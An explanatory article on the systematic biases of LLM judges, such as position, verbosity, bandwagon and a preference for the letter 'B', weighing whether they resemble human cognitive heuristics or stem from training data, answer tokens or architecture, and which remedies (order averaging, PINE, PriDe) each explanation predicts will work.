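# Are the biases of LLM judges cognitive biases? What the human analogy explains and where it misleads

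## What are LLM judges, and why are their errors called cognitive biases?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. The evaluator writes a prompt with a question, one or more answers and a grading scheme (a rubric), and the model replies with a verdict. Developers use LLM judges because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check against, and because human graders are slow and expensive. The judges make systematic errors, which researchers have mostly named after the biases that psychologists describe in people. Whether the names fit matters in practice because a wrong explanation of an error points to the wrong fix.

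### What a judge does

In pairwise choice, the judge reads one question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, gives an example. A user asks for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One model repeats, in slightly different words, that the money supply increases, while the other writes about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the second answer and calls it accurate. That answer is clearly more useful, but it wrongly says that interest rates rise when the central bank buys bonds.

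In single scoring, the judge reads one answer and scores it. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from the same study, includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, followed by a request to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The judge scores each reply out of 10.

Both formats have drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge. In either format, the evaluator can add a reference solution to the prompt. Without one, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math problems in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to some problems it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written independently, it accepted wrong answers in only 3 of 20.

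A benchmark averages many verdicts. An MT-Bench result is the mean of 160 scores, two for each question. Pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Chatbot Arena Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each model's output on 500 difficult user prompts with a baseline answer from another version of GPT-4. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that shifts every verdict in the same direction.

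Developers also use verdicts as training rewards. A reward model scores another model's answers, and the developer adjusts that model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The reward model is typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. An ordinary LLM judge can do the same job, and is then called a generative reward model. Judges also label data for training new models, and Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* that the judges' biases may spread to those models.

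A judge is usually trained in the same way as a chatbot. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good replies, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference training then uses records of which of two answers a person or a model preferred. The later stages can change a model a great deal even when they use little data. Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, pretrained on a trillion tokens, and tuned it on about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

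Preference training was also why they expected a model could stand in for human raters, since the model had already learned human preferences. The results supported this. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But a model that learns raters' preferences can also learn their quirks.

### Heuristics and biases in people

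The psychological vocabulary goes back largely to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which argued that people reduce hard questions about probability to simpler operations, called heuristics. In their opening example, an object appears closer the more sharply we see it. This rule has some validity because distant objects do look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze. The error is a bias because it is systematic, and anyone who knows the shortcut can predict when it will occur.

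Judgments about people show the same structure. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Bayes' rule implies that the odds of "engineer" should differ between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. The estimates hardly differed, because subjects were judging how much the sketch resembled an engineer. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but went to 50% when they had a sketch with no relevant information.

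Tversky and Kahneman called such shortcuts economical and usually effective, so it makes sense for a mind with limited time and memory to use them. They also distinguished these biases from wishful thinking, because people made several of the errors even when they were rewarded for correct answers. Experienced researchers made them too when they relied on intuition.

In this scheme, psychologists observe a pattern of errors, the bias, and infer the mental shortcut, or heuristic, that explains it. Researchers studying LLM judges borrowed the names of the biases far more readily than they identified any heuristics.

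### How the vocabulary moved to judges

Zheng and colleagues described three biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, even GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. To test it, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Self-enhancement bias, a term they took from research on social cognition, is a judge's preference for its own answers, though their data could not establish whether judges have it. They suspected that position bias came from the training data or the models' left-to-right design, and they proposed no psychological causes.

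*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) made the word "cognitive" prominent. In its benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs, in both orders and under aliases such as "System Star". Four of the six biases it tests are "implicit", meaning they can appear without any misleading addition to the prompt. For the other two, called "induced", the tester adds a false statistic ("85% believe that System Star is better") or an irrelevant remark about what System Star likes to eat.

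About 40% of all comparisons showed signs of bias. Most judges followed the invented majority more than 70% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. GPT-4 and LLaMA never did, but LLaMA's result means little because it seldom produced a usable verdict. Koo and colleagues also measured how closely rankings matched, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The score was 0.44 between judges and people, compared with 0.54 among people.

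The study also gave four of the tests to human raters and compared their results with those of Vicuna, an LLM judge. People sided with the invented majority in 47% of cases and Vicuna in 81%. The figures were 35% and 78% for the irrelevant remark, and almost the same for length, at 52% and 53%. Koo and colleagues concluded that models show human-like biases in a stronger form. One 13-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and we cannot tell from matching scores whether a rater and a model followed the majority for the same reason.

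*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doubled the list to twelve biases with a benchmark called CALM. The two lists correspond as follows.

| What the tester varies | Name in CoBBLEr | Name in CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | order bias | position |
| Length | salience bias | verbosity |
| Real model names in place of aliases | compassion fade | compassion fade |
| Whether the judge wrote the answer | egocentric bias | self-enhancement |
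| A claimed majority | bandwagon effect | bandwagon |
| An irrelevant remark | attentional bias | distraction |
| An invented citation | – | authority |
| An emotional tone | – | sentiment |
| A note on the author's social identity | – | diversity |
| Faulty reasoning behind a correct result | – | fallacy oversight |
| Solving the question step by step first | – | chain of thought |
| News that the answer is a revision | – | refinement-aware |

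Some of these names mean something quite different in psychology, where compassion fade is the decline of empathy as the number of identifiable people in need grows. Koo and colleagues explicitly redefined it as a change of verdict when real model names replace aliases, which involves neither compassion nor the number of people in need. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) test much the same cue, a label such as "GPT-4:" in front of an answer, and call it prestige.

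CALM tests a judge for bias by changing one thing in the prompt and asking for a verdict again. For example, a model adds an invented book reference to the weaker of two solutions to a vector problem, and the evaluator checks whether the verdict changes. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Six judges from 2024 had robustness rates between 61% and 79% when the prompt claimed that a majority favored one answer. They repeated between 86% and 93% of their verdicts when the evaluator sent the unaltered prompt twice, so some of the changes were noise.

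Most of these tests rely on a definition of bias that involves no psychology. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically because of a feature that the evaluator has declared irrelevant to quality. For single scores, Xu and colleagues write the condition for an unbiased judge as $E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]$, meaning that the expected score $s$ stays the same when a transformation $T$ alters only the surface of the input $x$. What counts as bias therefore depends on what the evaluator declares irrelevant. A judge that marks down an answer for an implausible, invented citation may be judging well, even if the evaluator has declared citations irrelevant.

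The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent again. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. None of the five newer judges met the study's threshold for bandwagon or compassion-fade bias, but emotional tone and citations still affected their verdicts. Verbosity bias changed direction, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and all five newer judges penalized it. CALM had padded the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalizes padding look robust.

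Researchers still test most of the biases in the catalogue. Casu and colleagues used the same nine in November 2026 and measured self-preference separately, while Xu and colleagues covered prestige, verbosity, bandwagon, authority, sentiment, refinement and diversity. Researchers also keep adding new biases and naming them in the same style. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) adds a pull towards earlier scores, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds "rationalization bias".

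### What "cognitive" can mean

Someone who calls these errors cognitive may be making any of three claims, and writers seldom specify which.

The mildest claim is that LLM judges behave like people in being swayed by the same cues. Experiments that compare a judge's inputs and outputs can settle this for each cue. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses the phrase "functional analogs of human cognitive biases", which is close to this claim.

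A stronger claim is that human and LLM biases have similar causes. Ye and colleagues suggest that sentiment bias may reflect the affect heuristic, the human habit of relying on feelings instead of making an assessment. Their results don't fit this explanation well. Judges tended to disfavor emotional versions of an answer, even cheerful ones, a pattern that a preference for neutral prose would also produce. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. They add that their verdict flips "describe how a judge's output changes with its input, not why". The same limit applies to every catalogue of biases built by changing the input and recording the verdict.

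Similar behaviour does not establish the further claim that whatever helps a person judge fairly will help a model. A remedy can also work for both when the causes of their biases differ. If an evaluator shows the judge two answers in both orders and counts a win only when the verdict stays the same, position alone cannot make either answer win, whatever caused the bias.

These claims can be tested as two rival diagnoses. Under the heuristic diagnosis, a judge bias is a mental shortcut like those psychologists describe in people, and it responds to the same remedies. Under the artifact diagnosis, it is a by-product of training data, preference labels, answer tokens or architecture, and changing these removes it. Both often appear in the same paper. Casu and colleagues write that judge biases "follow the pattern of human cognitive biases", and a paragraph later offer an untested architectural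 hypothesis: in standard models, the second answer can draw on the first, but not the reverse.

An inherited human bias lies between the two and is easy to mistake for a shared heuristic. It is a regularity of human writers or raters that a model has learned from their text or labels without sharing the process behind it. Suppose that raters slightly favour long answers, perhaps because length suggests effort. A model trained on their choices learns to favour long answers too, but without the impression of effort that led the raters to do so. Koo and colleagues hint at this route when they note that most models are "tuned on human data". When Ye and colleagues write that models have "inherited" a human cognitive trait, they could mean the shortcut itself or only the pattern it left in the data. On either reading, we would expect a judge to err in the same direction as its raters, so telling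 the two apart requires looking at how the bias arose in training or at what makes it go away.

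## What does each diagnosis predict about which fixes will work?

Finding a fix that removes a bias can help identify its cause, but only if the possible explanations predict that different fixes will work. Suppose a judge compares two answers, labelled "A" and "B", and picks the first one too often. There are at least five possible explanations.

A judge that favors the first answer may be using a shortcut like a person's, answering an easy question about order in place of a hard one about quality. It may have learned the preference from raters who slightly too often chose the first answer they read. It may have a prior on answer tokens, giving "A" a higher probability than "B" whatever the answers contain. Its architecture may treat early text differently from late text. Or the two answers may be so close in quality that the judge is uncertain and something irrelevant determines its choice.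 Uncertainty explains when a judge would fall back on position, but not why it would choose the first place over the second.

The table shows how each fix should affect this judge's bias if the cause at the top of the column were the only one.

| Fix | Human-like shortcut | Preference learned from raters | Prior on answer tokens | Architecture | Uncertainty between close answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
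| Warn the judge | little | some | little | none | none |
| Make it reason longer | large | little | some | some | large, if it finds a difference |
| Swap the order and average | cancels the bias | cancels the bias | cancels the bias | cancels the bias | cancels the bias, leaving a near-tie |
| Rename the options | none | none | bias changes, but may not shrink | none | none |
| Rebalance the training labels | little | large | large, if one label was too common | little | little |
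| Change the attention pattern to hide the order | removes the bias | removes the bias | none, while the labels stay | removes the bias | removes the bias |
| Use a larger model | some | none, or worse | unclear | little | large |

### Working through the rows

Warning a judge about a bias should help most when the bias is a preference learned from raters, because instruction tuning also taught the model to follow requests. A warning doesn't change the attention mechanism or make close answers easier to tell apart, and there is no obvious way it would even out the probabilities of two letters. Warnings also do little for people, so a human-like shortcut may not respond to them either. A failed warning is therefore compatible with nearly every cause, including the human one. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5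 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. To measure bias, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four results. It was 5.5 points without the warning and 6.1 with it.

Longer reasoning should help under most of the diagnoses. It lets a judge compare the answers instead of relying on a shortcut, and it may reveal a difference between close answers. Written reasoning usually names the winner before the verdict, so a prior toward one answer letter has little influence on the verdict. It can also bring points from both answers together at the end of the text, where the model can use all of them. Only a learned preference should persist easily, since the judge can write arguments that support it.

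The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering reduces position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option of each multiple-choice question through all four positions and compared accuracy in the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the gap from 15.3 points to 5.1 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 12.1 to 2.7 for one with 235 billion. Models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer were nearly immune. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that pairwise judges had fewer extreme disagreements between the two answer orders when they did not write out their reasoning. This may be because reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, while two decent open-ended answers may not differ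 much in quality.

A little algebra shows why averaging over both orders works whatever the cause. Let $d$ be the judge's estimate of how much better answer 1 is than answer 2, and let $b$ be the advantage of standing first. The verdict rests on $d + b$ when answer 1 comes first and on $d - b$ when it comes second. The average is

$$\frac{(d+b)+(d-b)}{2} = d.$$

The calculation doesn't depend on the source of $b$, so the success of averaging doesn't show where $b$ comes from. Averaging also can't remove a bias that stays with the answer when the order changes, such as a preference for length. For example, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that models could often pick the correct option on legal exams without seeing the question. Removing the effect of option order changed their accuracy by at most 0.022, because whatever made the correct option recognisable moved with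 it.

Renaming the options should change the bias only if the option tokens cause it. Even then the bias may not shrink, because the model has priors about the new names too. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues replaced A/B/C/D with 1/2/3/4, GPT-3.5's bias fell from 5.5 to 3.8, but with (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) it rose to 8.1. Two other changes gave clearer evidence that tokens were the cause. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, left the bias at 5.1, while removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. A preference for a position in the list would have produced the opposite pattern, because shuffling would have spread it evenly over the letters and removing the letters would have left it unchanged.

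That result doesn't hold for every model. Several of the 20 models in the study kept a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models it grew slightly on some tests. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that removing the letters led models writing exam questions to put the correct answer first more often. A model can have both a letter preference and a position preference that partly cancel, so removing one may expose the other.

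Rebalancing the training labels should work well against a preference learned from raters. If the raters chose the first answer too often, the developer can swap the order of the answers in half of the training pairs so that position no longer predicts the winner. The developer can also rebalance the answer letters if one was correct too often. But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues doubted that unbalanced letters fully explained why models prefer certain letters, because models of different sizes trained on the same data favoured different ones.

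Success in training is also hard to interpret. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 overview, describes a method that rewards a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, which discourages position bias whatever its source. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes a related criticism of OffsetBias, a training set for judges and reward models, because its examples come from generic errors in answers and don't target particular mechanisms of bias. Failure is a little more informative. *JudgeLM* (2023) fine-tuned a model for judging and found that it still preferred the first answer, so training a model to judge is not enough by itself to remove position bias.

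Changing the attention pattern is a less decisive test of architecture than it seems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, start from the fact that only two parts of a standard LLM process a token differently depending on where it stands. These are causal attention, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and position encoding, which marks where tokens stand relative to one another. Their method, PINE, lets the competing answers draw on each other and assigns their positions by how strongly the model's attention links them, ignoring their order in the prompt. The researchers prove that the output stays the same when the answers change places. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test set for judges, PINE raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 78.9% to 87.6%.

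A judge that cannot detect the order can't prefer the first answer for any reason, human-like or otherwise. PINE's success therefore shows how order reaches the verdict, but not why the judge favours one position. Wang and colleagues also tested a more informative partial change, in which they blocked attention between documents but kept the position encoding, and compared the results with normal operation. Causal attention generally favoured distant text and position encoding favoured nearby text, which suggests that each component has its own positional bias. PINE also beat averaging, by 73.4% to 69.0% for Llama-3-8B on the same reasoning questions. If order only added a constant $b$, we would expect the two methods to do about equally well.

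A larger model should separate close answers better, and it should need fewer shortcuts if those save scarce capacity. It usually has the same kind of attention mechanism, so a purely architectural bias should persist. A preference learned from raters might grow, because a larger model can fit the raters' choices more closely. Li and colleagues found an average gap of 20.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.8 for the 32-billion model and 6.6 for the 235-billion model. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found that larger size reduced them by up to 39.5%. Neither result isolates the effect of size, since larger models usually differ in their training too.

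### Which results discriminate

Letting the judge declare a tie helps separate uncertainty from preference. If a judge relies on position only when it can't tell which answer is better, it should stop doing so once it can call them equal, whereas a real preference should persist. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. On a scale where 1 means always favouring the first answer, no judge's position bias exceeded 0.04. The same judges also compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Their preference, mostly for markdown, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. These results suggest that the judges in this experiment used position as a fallback but had a real preference about formatting.

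Identical answers, however, are easy to call a tie. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used similar but not identical summaries of the same article. When four judges had to choose a winner, they chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Offering "equal" as an option made the verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When each criterion was judged separately, combining the "equal" option with a written analysis of each summary cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using neither. Zarei and colleagues think judges use position as a fallback, but the pairs on which a judge's verdict flipped were barely more similar than the rest. They argue that nearly all their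 pairs were close, which may be right, but then the comparison couldn't have shown much.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) support the fallback account more directly in an older study, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They found that order mattered more on tests where models made more errors. For questions on which reordering changed the answer, they also asked the models whether more than one option could be highly probable. The answer was yes in over 94% of cases. A model's answers about its own uncertainty are weak evidence, but the correlation between order effects and errors doesn't depend on them.

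In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and chose whichever came second in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first only 27 times. Neither a fixed prior on "A" nor a fixed habit of favouring whatever comes first can explain both results. Zarei and colleagues reversed the direction of the bias for some judges by moving the article from before the summaries to after them, and in seven of eight settings the judge favoured the summary next to the article. This suggests that the bias comes from the layout of the prompt, and so from attention, more than from a shortcut about first and last.

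### How human-like are the errors in general?

The heuristic column would deserve more weight if models usually made mistakes the way people do. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that they do, and that models reproduce human biases on classic psychological tasks, often in exaggerated form. They also point out that models describe African Americans positively when asked directly but judge the same text more harshly when it is in African American English, much as people who disown a prejudice may still act on it.

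*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) offers some of the most detailed support. In the study, 1,648 people made decisions in a chat after either an easy or a demanding conversation. They responded to the framing of the options and favoured the status quo, and the demanding conversation strengthened some of these effects. Models given a person's background and the conversation predicted choices with the same biases and the same effect of mental load. But the models were asked to predict people's choices, which a good psychologist could do without sharing their biases. GPT-4 models also matched people better than the newer GPT-5 did.

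Other researchers find errors that people rarely make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve tasks from the psychological literature, ten times each. Every model gave more wrong answers that were illogical or miscalculated than wrong answers typical of people. For GPT-4, 4% of all answers showed the human bias and 15% were wrong in some other way. The researchers also included versions of the tasks that people find easier, which comes close to testing the heuristic diagnosis. Only one of the four comparisons showed most of the models also doing better on the easier version. These models are long out of date, and the familiar versions may have been in their training data.

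In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models current in spring 2026. Average accuracy was 0.96 on textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when they disguised famous puzzles in new stories. One disguised puzzle alters the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door to show a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one. The host was certain to show that sheep if the contestant's door hides the special one, but had only a one-half chance of showing it if the contestant's door hides the car. Staying is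 therefore twice as likely to win as switching.

Several models said "switch", the right answer to the original puzzle. People new to that puzzle usually see no reason to switch, so the models weren't repeating the usual human mistake. They seem to have recognised the puzzle and recalled its solution. Avena and colleagues nevertheless write that models have "inherited flawed reasoning heuristics from their training data", and explicit reasoning did help on the counterintuitive problems, as the heuristic diagnosis predicts. But explicit reasoning gave no clear protection when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. These suggestions did the most damage when they came with an argument written by another model, cutting accuracy by 34%. Arguments that the researchers wrote to reflect human biases cut it by 7%.

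A judge that makes non-human errors may still be able to judge. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways of wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability. One is to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something incidental to the task may have caused it. GPT-3.5's trouble with lettered options is a plausible case, since most of its bias disappeared when the letters were removed. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. For example, a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can still add. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as a condition that a model has to meet. Labeling an LLM judge "human-like" or "not human-like" is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what produces its verdicts.

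### Is the choice a false one?

One could object that the two diagnoses don't compete, because an inherited human bias is both human and an artifact of the data. *SCOPE* (2025) combines them. It says that models, "like humans", seem to favour the first or last option unconsciously, suggests that tokenizers and decoders may be responsible, and recommends "cognitive debiasing strategies".

The objection is right about where many biases come from, though probably not all of them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models exaggerate the biases in their data and develop new ones, such as preferences between invented social groups that no training text could have described. Many biases have also grown from one generation of models to the next. The researchers conclude that cleaner data will help but probably won't be enough.

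These points don't fit well with the claim that models embody human distortions. A bias that is absent from the human data must come from the model or its training. A model can also exaggerate a human preference without any human-like process. If raters prefer markdown in 57% of otherwise equal pairs, a judge that always picks the answer most raters would prefer will choose markdown every time. Soumik found a similar pattern in a sample of only 30 pairs, where two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average and four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

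Where a bias came from and how it works in the judge are separate questions. If human raters liked markdown because it was easier to skim, giving them more time could help. An LLM judge that learned this preference from them would benefit from more time only if it used the time to compare the content, but stripping the formatting from both answers would remove the cue. Biases with different origins can also need the same fix. A preference for "A" might come from human-written exams or from an accident of training, but in both cases the judge favors that token before it considers the answers.

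Zheng, Zhou and colleagues built a remedy on this idea. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter multiplied by its belief in the option:

$$P_{\text{observed}} \propto P_{\text{prior}} \times P_{\text{belief}}.$$

PriDe estimates the prior by rearranging the options in a small sample of questions, then divides the judge's probabilities on the remaining questions by it. Suppose the prior is 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and the judge gives "A" 0.55 and "B" 0.45. Dividing gives about 0.92 and 1.13, which rescale to about 45% and 55%, so the judge favours "B" once the prior is removed. The calculation works without knowing where the prior came from. It also doesn't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its place in the list, because the two always go together in an ordinary prompt.

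Some remedies don't require knowing how the judges acquired a bias. Zarei and colleagues held every summary to a tenth of the length of its article, revising any that missed the target. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before this change and 57% after it. The remedy would have worked whether the judges had learned to prefer longer summaries from raters or in some other way.

The origin of a bias matters more to a developer who wants to prevent it in the next model, because rebalancing the training data requires knowing which labels or texts to change. Someone who evaluates models with a finished judge usually can't change its training, so knowing the mechanism is more useful for choosing which remedies to try.

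## Is a preference for the first answer, or for the answer labelled "B", like a human order effect?

People remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, and when they compare alternatives they often favour the one they saw most recently. An LLM judge that favours an answer because of its place in the prompt behaves similarly, but it is risky to explain both in the same way. In an early case, two explanations borrowed from psychology stopped fitting the data when the researchers moved the letters that labelled the options.

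### The preference for "B"

*Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a judge built from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (2023). The researchers wanted to know when a model would go along with human judgments that were clearly wrong, so they first had to check that it could judge the material on its own. The task, which looked easy, was to classify 10,000 snippets from film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The prompt listed "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" and started the model's reply with an open bracket, so that the next token would be a letter. The researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B".

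The judge answered "(B) Positive" to nearly everything, so it classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. Two human biases could explain this. People tend to prefer positive words and responses (positivity bias), and "Positive" was the more pleasant word. People also tend to prefer the alternative they saw last (recency bias), and "Positive" was the last option.

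In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the words so that the options read "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The judge now leaned toward "Negative", which ruled out positivity bias and seemed to confirm recency bias. A third experiment checked this by listing "(B)" above "(A)". Recency bias predicts a preference for "(A)" in this layout, but the judge still leaned toward "(B)".

| Options, from top to bottom | Positivity bias predicts | Recency bias predicts | A preference for "B" predicts | The judge leaned toward |
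|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The researchers knew of no human preference for options labelled "B", and wrote that at first it "didn't even occur to us to look for it". When they renamed the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", accuracy averaged over the two classes rose from 57.5% to 85.5%. They concluded that they had removed the bias, which is slightly too strong, because accuracy was 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones, a gap of 21 points that now ran in the other direction. The new labels are also the initials of the words they stand for, so they may have helped the judge in ways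 other than avoiding the letter B.

Some readers found the result less mysterious. One commenter, a former full-time tutor, said that people who prepare students for tests have known for decades that B is a good guess. The tutor used to tell students to guess B when they had no idea, and recalled a 2002 state mathematics test on which 38% of the correct answers were B. The tutor argued that test writers are bad at placing correct answers at random, and that a language model is closer to imitating test writers than test takers.

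If that is right, the bias has a human origin but involves no human heuristic. Students apply their rule when they don't know the answer, but Llama 2 chose "B" even though it could classify most of these reviews, as the run with P and N showed. It would have learned only that "B" is a likely token after text that looks like an exam question.

There is little evidence for the tutor's explanation, though, and the explanation does not generalise well. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 exam questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C, choosing it for 32.3%. Even models trained on the same data favour different letters, and these differences are hard to explain by answer keys alone. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues suspect an interaction between the training data, its order, the model's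 size and the training settings. Test writers may well have contributed to Llama 2's preference for B, but that explanation is incomplete because it accounts for only one letter in some models.

### Measuring the letter and the place

In an ordinary prompt, B is always the second option, so a preference for the letter can't be told apart from a preference for the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues point out that early reports of GPT-4 favouring "Assistant 1" have this problem. The model might have preferred the number or whichever answer came first. The third film-review experiment separates label from position, as did the tests that traced most of GPT-3.5's bias to the letters.

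The effect on scores can be large. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a standard knowledge test rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a practical fix. It is even less practical for a judge, which would need another way to identify the better of two long answers.

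Their remedy, PriDe, keeps the letters and divides out the model's prior for them, as the previous section described. The harder part is to estimate that prior without knowing which answers are correct. PriDe asks the same question several times, rotating the answers so that each one stands under each letter exactly once. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $o_i$ the answer that originally stands under it, and $I$ one of the $n$ rotations, then

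$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i\mid I)\right),\qquad P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i)\propto\frac{P_{\text{observed}}(d_i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}.$$

The softmax undoes the logarithm and rescales the results to add up to 1, so each letter's prior is the rescaled geometric mean of its probability over the rotations. Here is an invented example with four answers.

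| Answers under A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Prior (rescaled) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the original order, the judge picks A, which is answer 1. Dividing the first row by the prior gives 0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 0.8, which rescale to about 17%, 17%, 50% and 17%. With the prior removed, the judge's top choice is answer 3, which was labelled C. The geometric mean isolates the prior because every answer has appeared under every letter once. A strong answer therefore multiplies each letter's product by the same factor, which cancels when the letters are compared.

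Doing this for every question would require four runs instead of one. Because PriDe averages the priors from a sample, it needs only about 1.15 runs per question when the sample is 5%. PriDe mostly changed verdicts in which the model had little confidence, and the new verdict was usually the model's second choice. A prior for a letter therefore seems to distort verdicts mainly when the options are close.

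PriDe works less well when the preference varies from question to question. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, tried it on judges that compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They measured how often a judge chose the same answer after the two had swapped places. PriDe raised that share from 25.2% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 66.7% for Qwen3-8B. PriDe divides by one constant prior, so it should have done better if a constant prior were the only problem. More than half of the Llama judge's verdicts still changed with the order, which suggests that its preference depended on the pair it was comparing, or that many of its verdicts were unstable to begin with.

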